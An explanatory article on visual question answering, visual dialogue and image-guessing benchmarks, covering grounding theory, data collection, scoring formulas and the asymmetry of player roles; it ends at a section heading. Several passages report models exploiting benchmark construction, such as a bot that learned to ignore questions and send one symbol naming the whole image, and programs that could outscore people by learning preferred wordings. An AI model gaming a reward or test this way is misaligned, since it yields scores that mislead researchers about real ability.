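# Visual question answering and visual dialogue benchmarks: what their asymmetric roles do and do not test

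## What are visual question answering, visual dialogue and guessing games?

Researchers use visual question answering, visual dialogue and image-guessing games to test whether a computer program can use language about pictures. These tasks took their present form in the mid-2010s, when neural networks had become good at recognising objects in photographs and researchers turned to what a program could say about them. Most programs that attempt these tasks today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In all three, one participant asks questions and another answers, and in most versions they never switch roles.

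Visual question answering is the simplest of the three tasks. The program receives a picture and one question in ordinary language, and it must produce the answer. For a picture of a table laid for breakfast, the question might be "How many of the cups are empty?" and the answer "two". Each question is handled separately, even when several are about the same picture. Earlier attempts at the task drew their questions from templates or their answers from short fixed lists. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) used questions that people wrote in their own words. Some call for counting and some for recognising a kind of cheese, while others, such as "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", call for knowing what glasses are for.

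In visual dialogue the questions come in a series. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) defined the task so that the program receives a picture, the dialogue history (the earlier questions and answers) and a new question. At the same breakfast table, a questioner might ask whether anyone is sitting down and learn that a woman and a small boy are. The next questions could be "What is he eating?" and "Does she have the same?", which make sense only in light of the earlier turns. The questioner cannot see the picture and has only a one-line caption, so the questions help build a mental image of the scene. The answerer sees the picture and may phrase the answers freely, but the task explicitly forbids asking the questioner anything in return.

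Guessing games give the questions a goal that a player can reach or miss. In *GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016), both players see the same picture, but only one, the oracle, knows which object in it is the target. The other asks questions that the oracle answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". At the breakfast table, the questioner might ask whether the object is food (no), on the table (yes), made of glass (yes) and the jug beside the boy (yes), and then pick the jug from a list. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) describes GuessWhich, in which the target is a whole picture. A person questions a program about a picture that only the program can see, and then tries to find that picture in a pool of similar ones. Both games are variants of the reference game, a much older task in which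 one player must get another to pick out a particular thing by talking about it.

### Why pictures?

Each of these tasks serves as a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset supplies the problems, and the metric summarizes successes and failures on individual outputs as a single number. A more recent version of the definition, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), also covers tests that include live interaction with people. GuessWhich, unlike visual question answering, needs this interaction.

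Language research borrowed the word "benchmark" from computing, where a benchmark measures a finished system that exists for some other purpose. In language research, as *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) points out, the thing under test is usually an algorithm that researchers have applied to the benchmark itself. Such a program may do nothing except answer questions from one dataset, so inferring a general ability from its score requires further argument. This point has less force for current vision-language models, which people do use for other things, but the argument is still needed. A high score on questions about photographs is evidence about conversation only if the questions test abilities that conversation requires.

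Researchers study conversation about pictures mainly because open conversation is very hard to mark. Das and colleagues describe a spectrum of dialogue. At one end are dialogues with a practical goal, such as booking a flight, where the shorter the conversation the better. At the other end is casual chat, where a long conversation counts as a good one. Entrants to Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize, for example, were asked to build a program that could keep people engaged for twenty minutes. A program can do well at the first kind by filling in slots on a form, and at the second by putting on a personality and dodging questions. Conversation about a picture falls between the two. It needs no goal set in advance, but a researcher can still mark each answer separately, because whether two of the cups are empty, for example, is a fact about the photograph.

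Agrawal and colleagues had made a similar case against image captioning, the task of describing a picture in a sentence. Many different captions suit the same picture, and there was no reliable way to score them automatically, whereas a question usually asks for something specific and a word or two will answer it. De Vries and colleagues argued that no automatic measure of free dialogue agreed well with human judges, but that a guessing game is easy to score by its task success, the share of games in which the players find the right object.

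All of this makes the content of an answer easy to check. It is much less help in checking whether the two speakers understood each other, because the photograph doesn't show that.

### Two meanings of grounding

Researchers often describe these tasks as "grounded" in vision, and the word needs care, because it has two established meanings.

The older debate in artificial intelligence is about how a symbol gets its meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads to more characters, and the search never reaches what any of them mean. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher the characters, as cryptologists have done with other scripts, but a person with no first language could not. Harnad thought a program that only manipulates symbols was in that second position,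 and he proposed tying some words to perception. On his account, telling two horses apart requires only something like a stored copy of how each one looks, while calling something a horse requires picking out the features that reliably separate horses from mules and anything else one might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to those features. Once a few words are grounded this way, they can be used to define others, so a person who knows horses and stripes could recognise a first zebra from the description "horse with stripes".

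Visual grounding is the link between words and what is seen. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) illustrates it with the Italian word "pasticciotto", which will puzzle most readers until they see a picture of one. A program that answers "two" when asked how many cups in a photograph are empty has to connect "cup" and "empty" to regions of the image, and visual question answering was meant to test that ability.

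The second meaning comes from psychology. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that speakers share and know they share. People in conversation have to keep their common ground up to date, and Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It can be called conversational grounding to distinguish it from Harnad's problem.

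Clark and Brennan's leading example is a recorded exchange in which a man they call Alan says to Barbara, haltingly, "do you and your husband have a car". She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". Clark and Brennan hold that Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he finished the sentence, because Barbara might not have noticed his words, heard them properly or grasped what he meant. The question did not become part of what the two of them shared until she gave some sign that she had understood it. On their account, every contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases, a presentation by one person and an acceptance by the other.

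Listeners often show acceptance with just a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. A suitable answer is evidence that the answerer has understood the question, so a question-and-answer test involves some conversational grounding. It contains the easiest case, in which the first attempt succeeds.

When the first attempt fails, speakers use repair to fix the misunderstanding. Barbara's "have a car?" is a repair, as is correcting one's own slip mid-sentence or asking "which one?" How much people repair depends on what they need. They aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. In party conversation, a rough idea of where a new acquaintance lives is enough, but someone who plans to visit will ask for the street and number.

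People disagree about how closely the two kinds of grounding are related. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, argue that the psychologists' definition includes the other, and that language researchers have been working on a reduced version of it. In this reduced version, which they call static, a person asks for the weather, the program looks it up, and both treat the database as correct. In dynamic grounding, the program may first ask what the person means, and the two talk until they agree. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats the two notions as distinct but related, since speakers who want to refer to something must agree on how their words connect to the world. When judging a test, it is safer to keep them distinct, because a program could have one without the other. For example, it might correctly name every object on a breakfast table but fail to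 detect that its partner means a different cup.

Ilinykh, Zarrieß and Schlangen (2019) write in *Meet Up! A Corpus of Joint Activity Dialogues in a Visual Environment* that visual dialogue datasets should ideally lead to models that combine Harnad's sense of grounding with Clark's, but that this has proved surprisingly difficult. The imbalance between the two has lasted. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 448 papers that found ways of testing dynamic grounding in language models were still scarce.

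### Twelve figures and a screen

An experiment that predates all of these datasets shows most clearly how conversational grounding works when people talk about things they can see. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) wanted to overturn what they called the literary model of reference. In that model, a speaker refers to something as an author would for a distant reader, by choosing and saying a phrase that singles it out, and the listener only has to decode the phrase.

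Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards, and each card showed a tangram figure, an abstract black shape made of seven simple pieces that might look like a dancer to one person and like nothing in particular to another. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to rearrange a randomly ordered set to match. The director had to go through the positions in sequence, but otherwise the two could talk freely. They did this six times, and the experimenters shuffled both sets between rounds. Eight pairs took part, in sessions of about 25 minutes, and they put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

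Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth round was saying "the ice skater". The change from "a" to "the" fits a general pattern. In the first round directors always described a figure, because they could not yet count on the matcher seeing it the same way. In later rounds they mostly referred to it as something both already knew.

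Matchers did much of this work. In the first round, they asked the director for more description in 36% of placements, and in 37% they offered a detail of their own for the director to confirm ("kind of standing up?"). Sometimes they replaced the director's description with their own. One director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left, and the director was delighted with the phrase and used it in the next round. By the sixth round, matchers rarely did any of this. In 84% of placements the director simply named the figure and the matcher accepted, up from 18% in the first round.

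The number of cards left to place doesn't fully explain why the directors used fewer words. Each card placed leaves fewer to confuse with the next, so later figures in a round should need fewer words, and they did. But the count fell by 4.6 words per position in the first round and by only 0.4 in the sixth, whereas it should have fallen equally steeply in every round if the remaining cards were the whole explanation. To argue that practice alone doesn't explain the change either, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. People speaking into a tape recorder also shorten their descriptions less.

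Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that speaker and listener share the responsibility for a reference, and that both try to keep their combined effort low. This explains why speakers so often offer a description they suspect is inadequate, which the literary model cannot explain. It can take less effort to say something rough and let the other person fix it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) returned to the experiment a few years later and described the problem as one of coordination. Speaker and listener have to align their beliefs about the common ground, and they do so by collaborating.

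The evidence comes from only sixteen Stanford undergraduates, and the figures were chosen to be hard to describe. In a pilot with pictures of six common animals, many directors just said that number four was the zebra. People work out a description together when no ready name exists, and most things in everyday photographs have one. That alone would give players little need to negotiate over photographs, whatever the rules of the game.

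In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram task, only the director knew the right order, but either player could ask questions, make corrections or rename a figure at any point. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suspected that a speaker's position affects how much of this they do, and cited a 1983 study of job interviews in which interviewers often broke off to clear something up and applicants never did. Manners hold the applicant back in an interview, whereas in visual dialogue and GuessWhat?! the restriction is part of the rules. A person talking about a picture may have to connect words with what is in view, follow what has been said, notice and repair a misunderstanding, and agree with a partner on what to call something. Which of these abilities can a test reveal if one player may only ask and the other only answer?

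## How are the datasets collected and scored?

What a benchmark can test depends on the instructions given to the people who produced its questions and answers, and on how it is scored. VQA, VisDial, GuessWhat?! and GuessWhich all use photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each, and all rely on people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They differ in who sees the picture, what the answerer may say and how a program earns points.

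### VQA

Agrawal and colleagues used 204,721 photographs and added 50,000 clip-art scenes so that researchers could study reasoning without first solving object recognition in photographs. For each picture, three workers wrote one question each. They could see any questions already written about it, which encouraged variety.

In pilot studies, the researchers asked for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would struggle with, and the robot prompt produced the most varied and interesting ones. The final instructions described a robot that could already name every object and recognise places, poses, facial expressions and colours. They asked the worker to "stump this smart robot" with a question that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. Because the worker could also see the picture, the questions test the answerer, and the person asking usually knows the answer.

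Ten other workers then answered each question, following instructions to give "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence" and to avoid conversational language and opinions. Each also said whether they thought they had answered correctly. Three more people answered without seeing the picture, to test how well people could answer from common sense alone. The photographs have 614,163 questions and 7,984,119 answers, or thirteen answers per question. About 89% of the answers are a single word.

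Answers this short make automatic marking possible. The program's answer earns credit according to how many of the ten people gave exactly the same one:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

One match earns a third of a point, two earn two thirds, and three or more earn a full point. Before comparing answers, the scoring program lowercases the text, turns number words into digits and removes punctuation and articles, so "Two." and "2" count as the same answer. The dataset score is the average over all questions.

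A person's answer can only be checked against the other nine people's answers. To compare programs with people, Agrawal and colleagues explain in a footnote that they compute a program's score ten times, leaving out a different person each time, and take the average. Suppose the question is "What colour is the jug?", and four people said "white", three "off-white", two "tan" and one "cream". A program that answers "off-white" matches three people. In seven of the ten calculations all three remain and the score is 1. In the other three, one of them is missing and the score is two thirds. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × ⅔) ÷ 10, or 0.9, whereas a single calculation using all ten people would give 1.

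| Program's answer | People who gave it | Score from the simple formula | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| off-white | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| tan | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| cream | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| ivory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Ivory" and "it is white" both score zero, although "ivory" may describe the jug as well as "cream" does. Agrawal and colleagues considered more forgiving comparisons and rejected them. Measures that treat words as similar when they occur in similar contexts tend to group words that a test should distinguish, such as "left" and "right". The measures that translation researchers use compare sequences of several words, which one-word answers don't have.

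People do not get full marks under this rule. They scored 83.3% on photographs overall, with 95.8% on yes/no questions but only 72.7% on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. They lose points partly because they disagree and partly because they word the same answer differently; the average question drew 2.7 different answers. In the jug example, the ten people would average 0.67 when marked against one another, while a program that answers "white" would get 1. A program can therefore beat the human average by learning which wording most people prefer, without being any better at recognizing what is in the image. In 2015, models were still far from doing so, and the best one in the original paper scored 58.2%.

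The dataset also has a multiple-choice form with 18 options per question. These include the most common human answer, guesses from people who had not seen the picture, the ten most popular answers in the whole dataset and some answers to unrelated questions. To help detect whether makers had tuned their programs to the test, the organisers divided the test photographs into several parts and never published results on one of them. A much better score on the public part than on the hidden one suggested such tuning.

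A second, rebalanced version grew to more than 250,000 images and 1.1 million questions, according to the AI Index (2021). It kept ten answers per question, and *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) still describes the accuracy formula as the dataset's standard measure.

### VisDial

Das and colleagues collected VisDial, the visual dialogue dataset, by pairing two workers in a live chat. The questioner saw only a caption, while the answerer saw the caption and the photograph. The instructions encouraged the answerer to reply naturally, whereas VQA had asked for a brief phrase. The questioner had to wait for each answer before sending the next question. The workers could stop after ten rounds of question and answer.

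*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) reproduces one of these conversations, about a photograph captioned "A dog watching food cook in an oven." The questioner learned that the dog was brown and white and looked like a Brittany spaniel. When asked about a collar, the answerer said they were not able to see, and when asked about the food, they said it looked like beans. The questioner then asked about the oven's door, racks, knobs and handle before asking whether the beans were in a pot, and the answerer replied "Glass dish".

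Das and colleagues first showed the questioner a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, but people asked about the blur ("What is the pink patch at the bottom right?"), so the researchers went back to showing only the caption. Hiding the picture also helps because people who can see a picture mostly ask about things that are in it. Mechanical Turk had no tools for tasks that need two people at once, so the researchers built their own live chat system. If one worker dropped out, the other carried on alone until they had sent ten messages, and was still paid. The system discarded the conversation and started a new one about the same photograph.

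Version 0.9 of the dataset contains 1,232,870 question-answer pairs on about 123,000 photographs. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) describes version 1.0 as having 123,287 images for training, 2,064 for validation (checking a model during development) and 8,000 for the final test. Some test conversations stop before the tenth exchange.

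### Ranking a hundred answers

VQA's scoring method would not work for VisDial, because VisDial answers are longer, averaging 2.9 words against 1.1 in VQA, and two people who agree about a picture will rarely type the same phrase. Das and colleagues instead give the program 100 candidate answers in each round, along with the photograph, caption, dialogue history and new question, and it must rank the candidates from best to worst.

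The list of candidate answers always contains the human answerer's reply, along with the answers to the 50 most similar questions elsewhere in the dataset. To measure similarity, the researchers converted each question into numbers that reflect the meanings of its words. They represented the first three words separately because a question's opening ("how many", "what color is") largely determines what kind of answer it needs. Since the similar questions were about other photographs, their answers sound right but are often wrong. The list also includes the 30 most popular answers in the dataset, such as "yes", "no", "2" and "white". Answers to random questions fill the remaining space, and the list has no duplicates. For "What is the boy eating?", a program might have to rank "toast" above "looks like cereal", "pizza", "yes" and "a red jacket".

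A model that writes its own sentences can also be scored this way, by ranking the 100 candidates according to the probability the model assigns to each as a reply. Models trained to choose from such lists directly score higher. Das and colleagues' best one reached 0.597 on the main measure, against 0.526 for their best sentence-writing model. They had expected the gap, because a model trained on the lists can pick up regularities in how the lists were put together, and they doubted whether exploiting those regularities counts as progress.

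The main measure is mean reciprocal rank. The scorer divides 1 by the position of the human's answer in the program's ordering for each question, then averages the results. If a program places the human's answer 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th on four questions, the reciprocals are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and their mean is about 0.46. Recall at k is the share of questions for which the human's answer is among the first k candidates. In this example, recall at 1 is 25%, recall at 5 is 75% and recall at 10 is 100%. Das and colleagues also report the average position, which is 4.25 in this example. A lower average is better.

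These measures can rank the same two programs differently. Massiceti and colleagues imagine one program that puts the human's answer 1st five times and 10th five times, and another that puts it 2nd all ten times. The first has the higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.55 against 0.5, even though its average position is 5.5 and the other's is 2. The first also has higher recall at 1, but its recall at 5 is lower, 50% against 100%, and the two tie at 10, although Massiceti and colleagues say that it wins on all three. Reciprocal rank gives so much weight to first place that a program which is either exactly right or well off can outscore one that is always nearly right.

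A program taking this test doesn't really hold a conversation, because at every round it receives the human's earlier answers rather than its own. A wrong answer in the third round does no harm in the fourth. The program also can't steer the conversation, because the next human question is already recorded, though a different answer might have led to a different question. A few months after VisDial, several of its creators criticized this design in a 2017 paper by Das and colleagues. They said the test artificially drops the machine into a conversation between two people, asks it for one answer and then throws that answer away.

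### More than one right answer

The other weakness of the original measures is that only one of the 100 candidates counts as correct. Schwartz (2021), in *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog*, points out that a program loses points if it ranks "yes" first when the human typed "yeah". The way the lists are built makes this common, since similar questions often have similar answers. Massiceti and colleagues estimated that about a dozen candidates in a typical list are close enough to the human's answer to be plausible alternatives.

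For version 1.0, VisDial's creators asked several people to mark each of the 100 candidate answers as right or wrong for some of the questions. Massiceti and colleagues report four or five raters, while *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog* (Murahari et al., 2019), co-written by three of VisDial's creators, reports four. A candidate's relevance is the share of raters who accepted it. Devi Parikh, one of VisDial's creators, told Computer Vision News in 2018 that these ratings would decide the winners of that year's Visual Dialog challenge.

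The new measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which search-engine researchers had long used to judge lists of results. In its usual form, it divides each candidate's relevance by a discount of log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, about 1.58 for second and 2 for third. The scorer adds up these values and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ordering, so the best possible score is 1.

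Suppose the question is "Is the boy eating?" and the human answered "yes he is". All four raters accepted "yes", three accepted "yes he is", two accepted "I think so", and none accepted any other answer, so the relevances are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. A perfect ordering scores 1 + 0.75 ÷ 1.58 + 0.5 ÷ 2, or about 1.72. A program that ranks "I think so" first, "yes" second and "yes he is" third scores 0.5 + 1 ÷ 1.58 + 0.75 ÷ 2, or about 1.51. Its NDCG, the ratio of its score to the perfect score, is about 0.87. Its reciprocal rank is only 0.33, because that measure counts only the human's answer, which the program ranked third.

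The two measures can move in opposite directions on real data too. Murahari and colleagues trained a model to a mean reciprocal rank of 69.1 and an NDCG of 64.9, both out of 100. When they trained it further on the relevance ratings, its NDCG rose to 75.2 and its mean reciprocal rank fell to 52.2. They found that the ratings often favour vague, uncertain replies, and Schwartz also describes NDCG as favouring answers such as "I don't know". Raters tend to accept such replies because they are rarely wrong, even though they tell a questioner who is trying to imagine a scene little about it.

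The ratings are also rough. Massiceti and colleagues found that for about a fifth of the rated validation questions, no rater accepted the answer the human had given in the original conversation. For 18%, no candidate was accepted by all the raters. The ratings cover one question per image, less than 1% of the dataset. Massiceti and colleagues proposed dropping the lists, letting the program write its own answer and measuring how closely it resembles a set of acceptable ones. This is closer to what an answerer does in a conversation, but it requires comparing differently worded sentences automatically, a problem the lists were meant to avoid.

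### GuessWhat?!

In GuessWhat?!, only the oracle knows the target object. De Vries and colleagues chose photographs with three to twenty objects, since fewer would make the game trivial and more would make it too complicated, and they left out objects too small for a person to locate. The questioner sees the list of objects only after saying they are ready to guess, so until then any part of the scene might be the target. Each question carries a small penalty to discourage pointless ones.

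Workers first had to qualify by completing ten games with fewer than four mistakes or dropped connections. They earned bonuses for consecutive successes and could report partners who played badly, and the organisers banned players who were reported too often. More than 10,000 people took part, and the ten most active played over 2,000 games each. Because players' pay depended on finding the object quickly and often, these conversations are much more businesslike than VisDial's.

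The full dataset has 155,280 dialogues with 821,889 questions about 66,537 photographs, or about 5.3 questions per dialogue. The oracles answered "no" to 52.2% of questions, "yes" to 45.6% and "not applicable" to 2.2%. "Not applicable" covers questions that are ambiguous or can't be answered from the picture, such as whether a man is wearing glasses when his face is hidden.

Players found the object in 84.6% of games, missed it in 8.4% and left the remaining 7% unfinished, mostly because they lost their connection or ran out of time. Among finished games, the success rate was about 91%. It was 95% for photographs with three objects and fell to around 70% for those with twenty. Players almost always found large objects, but they found the smallest only about 60% of the time. Objects near the edge of a photograph were harder to find than those in the middle, and objects that come in groups,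 such as books or bananas, were also harder to find.

De Vries and colleagues also compared the number of questions with the number of objects. An ideal player would halve the remaining possibilities with every question and need at most five questions for twenty objects. A player who named the objects one by one might need nineteen. People fell in between. De Vries and colleagues suggest that questioners may overestimate the number of objects because they can't see the list, that some like to go through the objects in turn, and that some ask an extra question at the end in case the oracle has made a mistake.

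To test programs, de Vries and colleagues divided the game into three sub-tasks and trained a separate model for each. The oracle model receives a question and information about the target object, and must predict the human oracle's answer. Its score is the share of questions it gets wrong. Their best oracle model got 21.5% wrong on the test photographs, compared with 50.9% for always answering "no". For simplicity, these models don't receive the earlier questions, so they have little basis for answering one like "the one next to it?"

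The guesser model reads a complete human dialogue and a list of objects, then picks one object and is scored only on that choice. The best guesser was wrong 38.7% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the human players and 82.9% for random picking. This tests how well the model understands other people's questions and answers.

The question generator must write the next question, given the photograph and the conversation so far. This is harder to score, because many different questions would be equally good at any point. De Vries and colleagues therefore score it on complete games, in which the question generator asks five questions, the oracle model answers them, and the guesser model then picks an object. The question generator's score is the share of games that end with the wrong object, so it also depends on the mistakes of the other two models. For example, a sensible question can lose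 the game if the oracle model answers it wrongly.

### GuessWhich

In VisDial, the questioner uses the answers only to imagine the image. In 2017, Das and colleagues gave the questioner a goal by turning the task into a game between two programs, a questioner called Q-BOT and an answerer called A-BOT. Only A-BOT sees the photograph, but both start with a one-sentence caption. After a fixed number of questions and answers, Q-BOT must find the photograph in a large pool. The game needs no new human conversations, because both programs first learn to imitate the ones in VisDial and then improve through self-play, with a reward for doing well.

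An image-recognition network can summarise any photograph as a long list of numbers, and similar photographs get similar lists. After each exchange, Q-BOT guesses the hidden photograph's list. Both programs receive the same reward, which is the distance between the guess and the true list before the exchange minus the distance after it. Suppose the caption alone puts Q-BOT at a distance of 10, a useful answer brings it to 7, and a misleading one takes it back to 8. The rewards are 3 and −1. Their sum, 2, equals the starting distance minus the final one because the distances in between cancel out. The total reward therefore measures how much the whole conversation improved on the guess Q-BOT made from the caption alone.

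At the end, the researchers sort the pool of nearly 10,000 photographs by distance from Q-BOT's guess and record the rank of the true one. They report this rank as a percentile, so 95% means the true photograph is closer to the guess than 95% of the pool.

Any scheme that rewards only a good guess leaves room for a shortcut. If A-BOT could send numbers, it could ignore the question and send the network's summary of the photograph, and Q-BOT would guess perfectly. Das and colleagues gave this as one reason for making the programs communicate in English words. They saw a version of the shortcut in a toy experiment, where each "photograph" was one of 64 combinations of shape, colour and style and the programs used symbols with no preset meaning. When A-BOT had 64 or more symbols, its best strategy was to ignore Q-BOT's questions and name the whole combination with a single symbol. The researchers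 had to limit A-BOT to four symbols before the questions mattered.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the name GuessWhich to a version of the game in which a person takes Q-BOT's place. The player picks a photograph based on the caption, then asks nine questions and picks again after each answer. After the ninth, the player keeps clicking on photographs until the interface confirms the right one. A player who makes four wrong guesses first has ranked the right photograph fifth, for a reciprocal rank of 0.2. As in VisDial, the results are averages, but they are taken over games and use the rank of a photograph instead of an answer.

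Chattopadhyay and colleagues built each pool from the most typical photograph for one of COCO's 80 object categories, adding similar photographs at three different distances as measured by the recognition network. From the 80 pools, they chose ten that seemed neither too easy nor too hard. Each worker could play at most ten of the study's 560 games, because people who get used to a program learn to predict its answers and would have an advantage. The players' ranks are not comparable with Q-BOT's, because players search a small pool of similar photographs while Q-BOT searches thousands of assorted ones.

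### What each score rewards

Suppose a questioner asks whether "the cup" is empty when there are five cups on the table. A person would probably ask which one. In VQA that reply would almost certainly earn nothing, because credit goes to a single answer that matches what other people wrote, and their instructions ruled out conversation. In VisDial a program can only rank 100 recorded answers, given by people who were told not to ask questions back. It earns credit for ranking the human's answer, or the answers that raters accepted, near the top. The GuessWhat?! oracle's closest option is "not applicable", which counts as correct if the human oracle also chose it. In both guessing games, the questioner is scored only on the final guess, so a clarification would earn credit if it led to the right object or photograph, but so would a lucky guess after a muddled conversation.

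## In what ways are the two players unequal?

Researchers often call these games "asymmetric" but mean different things by it. *"Yes" and "No"* (Greco, Testoni and Bernardi, 2021) applies the word to GuessWhat?! and GuessWhich because one player always asks and the other always answers. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) applies it to conversations in which the designers have given each person private information that matters to the task, whatever each is allowed to say. The same game can therefore be symmetric in one sense and asymmetric in the other. In PhotoBook, two people chat about partly overlapping sets of photographs. *The PhotoBook Dataset* (Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2019) calls the game symmetric because neither player has a set role, but it is asymmetric by the definition Li and colleagues use, because neither player can see the other's photographs.

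The two players can be unequal in four separate ways: what each sees or knows, which moves each may make, whether each has a goal, and whether each must agree before the game ends.

### What each player sees or knows

In *Grounded Agreement Games*, Schlangen (2019) calls a game informationally symmetric when both players have the same type of information, even if the information itself differs. His example is MeetUp!, in which two players move separately through a set of photographed rooms and try to end up in the same one. Each sees only the room they are in, so neither is better informed. VisDial lacks this symmetry because one player has a photograph and the other has a sentence about it.

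In *Spot the Difference*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2022) sort games by who can see the scene. In VisDial and GuessWhich only one player sees it, and in GuessWhat?! both see all of it. In their own game, each player sees only one of two scenes, which are identical except for one object. They argue that such partly shared views are common in practice and that researchers have neglected them. Their example is a remote repair in which the customer looks at a broken machine and the inspector at a working one.

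In GuessWhat?!, both players see the same picture, but only the oracle knows the target. In GuessWhich, each player lacks something the other has. The questioner can't see the secret photograph, and the answering program can't see the pool of photographs the questioner must choose from. If the pool holds four breakfast tables that differ only in the colour of the cups, the program can't tell that the cups matter.

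People looking at the same scene can still misunderstand each other. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) distinguishes perceptual asymmetry, where people have different evidence, from propositional asymmetry, where they see the same scene but come to believe different things about it. A designer can create perceptual asymmetry by giving players different pictures, but propositional asymmetry can arise in any game.

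### Which moves each may make

De Vries and colleagues begin their paper with a short exchange about a dog. One speaker asks whether the other saw it, the other asks if it was the one in the corner, and the first replies, "No, the one that's running." A GuessWhat?! oracle could only answer "no". It knows which detail would help, but can confirm it only if the questioner happens to ask whether the dog is running.

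Rules can limit what players do as well as what they say. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, built a task in which two language models see the same three-by-three grid and must turn it into a target pattern, but one can place only crosses and the other only noughts. In another of their tasks, the models see different versions of a scene but have the same tools. So a designer can set the players' information separately from their permitted moves.

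### Who has a goal, and who must agree

Schlangen objects that GuessWhat?! and GuessWhich give a purpose to the questioner but not to the answerer, so the two have no joint purpose. GuessWhat?! is a partial exception, because de Vries and colleagues paid both questioners and oracles (the answerers) for successful games, though questioners got slightly more. An oracle therefore had a reason to want the questioner to find the object, but could help only by answering correctly, which is probably what Schlangen had in mind.

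Schlangen's other term, commitment symmetry, concerns how a game ends, and it holds when both players have to make sure that the game has succeeded. In MeetUp!, the game ends only after each player has separately signalled that they are in the same room, so each needs to be confident of where the other is. In GuessWhat?!, the questioner alone decides when to guess, even if the oracle's last few answers have plainly misled them. Schlangen also counts PhotoBook as a game of agreement, but its rule is weaker, because a round ends when each player has submitted labels for their own photographs, and neither has to accept the other's.

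| Game | What each player sees or knows | What each may say or do | Who has a goal | Who must agree before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | Both see the picture, and the asker usually knows the answer | One person writes a question, and others answer in a brief phrase without any contact | The asker, to stump an imaginary robot | Nobody |
| VisDial | The answerer sees the picture, the questioner only a caption | One only asks, the other only answers | The questioner, to imagine the scene | Nobody; they may stop after ten exchanges |
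| GuessWhat?! | Both see the picture, but only the oracle knows the object | One asks and guesses, the other says "yes", "no" or "not applicable" | The questioner, to find the object | Nobody; the questioner decides when to guess |
| GuessWhich | The answerer sees the secret picture, the questioner a caption and the pool | One asks and guesses, the other only answers | The questioner, to find the picture | Nobody; the final guessing starts after nine exchanges |
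| HCRC Map Task | Each has their own map, and only one map shows the route | Both talk freely, but only one draws | Both, to copy the route | No set rule |
| PhotoBook | Each sees six photographs, some of them the same | Both chat freely and label their own photographs | Both, to label the photographs correctly | Each submits their own labels |

The table's columns vary independently. In VQA both people see the picture, but the rules on moves are the strictest of all because the two never interact. In the game by Zheng and colleagues, which is not in the table, each player has their own view, but the questioner still asks and guesses while the answerer only answers. Programs generated the game's conversations from templates. A few templates let the questioner volunteer information, as in "I have four white objects, how about you?", but the answerer never asks anything.

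### The designers' case for unequal roles

Das and colleagues gave two reasons for making the roles in VisDial unequal. The roles give the conversation a purpose, because the questioner needs help to picture a photograph they cannot see. They also let researchers judge each answer objectively.

The arrangement also matched the uses that Das and colleagues had in mind, such as describing a scene to someone with impaired vision or reporting to a rescue robot operator who can't see the site. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave a similar reason for testing the answerer in GuessWhich, arguing that a program is more likely to play that role with a human partner.

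Because the questioners couldn't see the photograph, they asked some questions that couldn't be answered with certainty from it, and the answerers replied "I can't tell" or "I think so". Das and colleagues considered these exchanges good material for teaching a program to decline questions it lacks the information to answer.

Hernandez and Wilson add a more general argument for unequal information. If two players have the same information, either can succeed by assuming the other sees the same things. Such a task can test how efficiently they communicate, but it doesn't require them to work out what the other knows.

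These are good reasons, but they support different parts of VisDial's design. The unequal information gives the conversation its purpose, since one person has seen the photograph and the other wants to know about it. It would still do so if the answerer could ask questions too. The ban on counter-questions keeps the dialogue easy to score, because a counter-question would turn the questioner's next message into an answer and break up the question-answer pairs that researchers score. The ban therefore needs its own justification, and an older task shows what happens without a ban.

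### The Map Task

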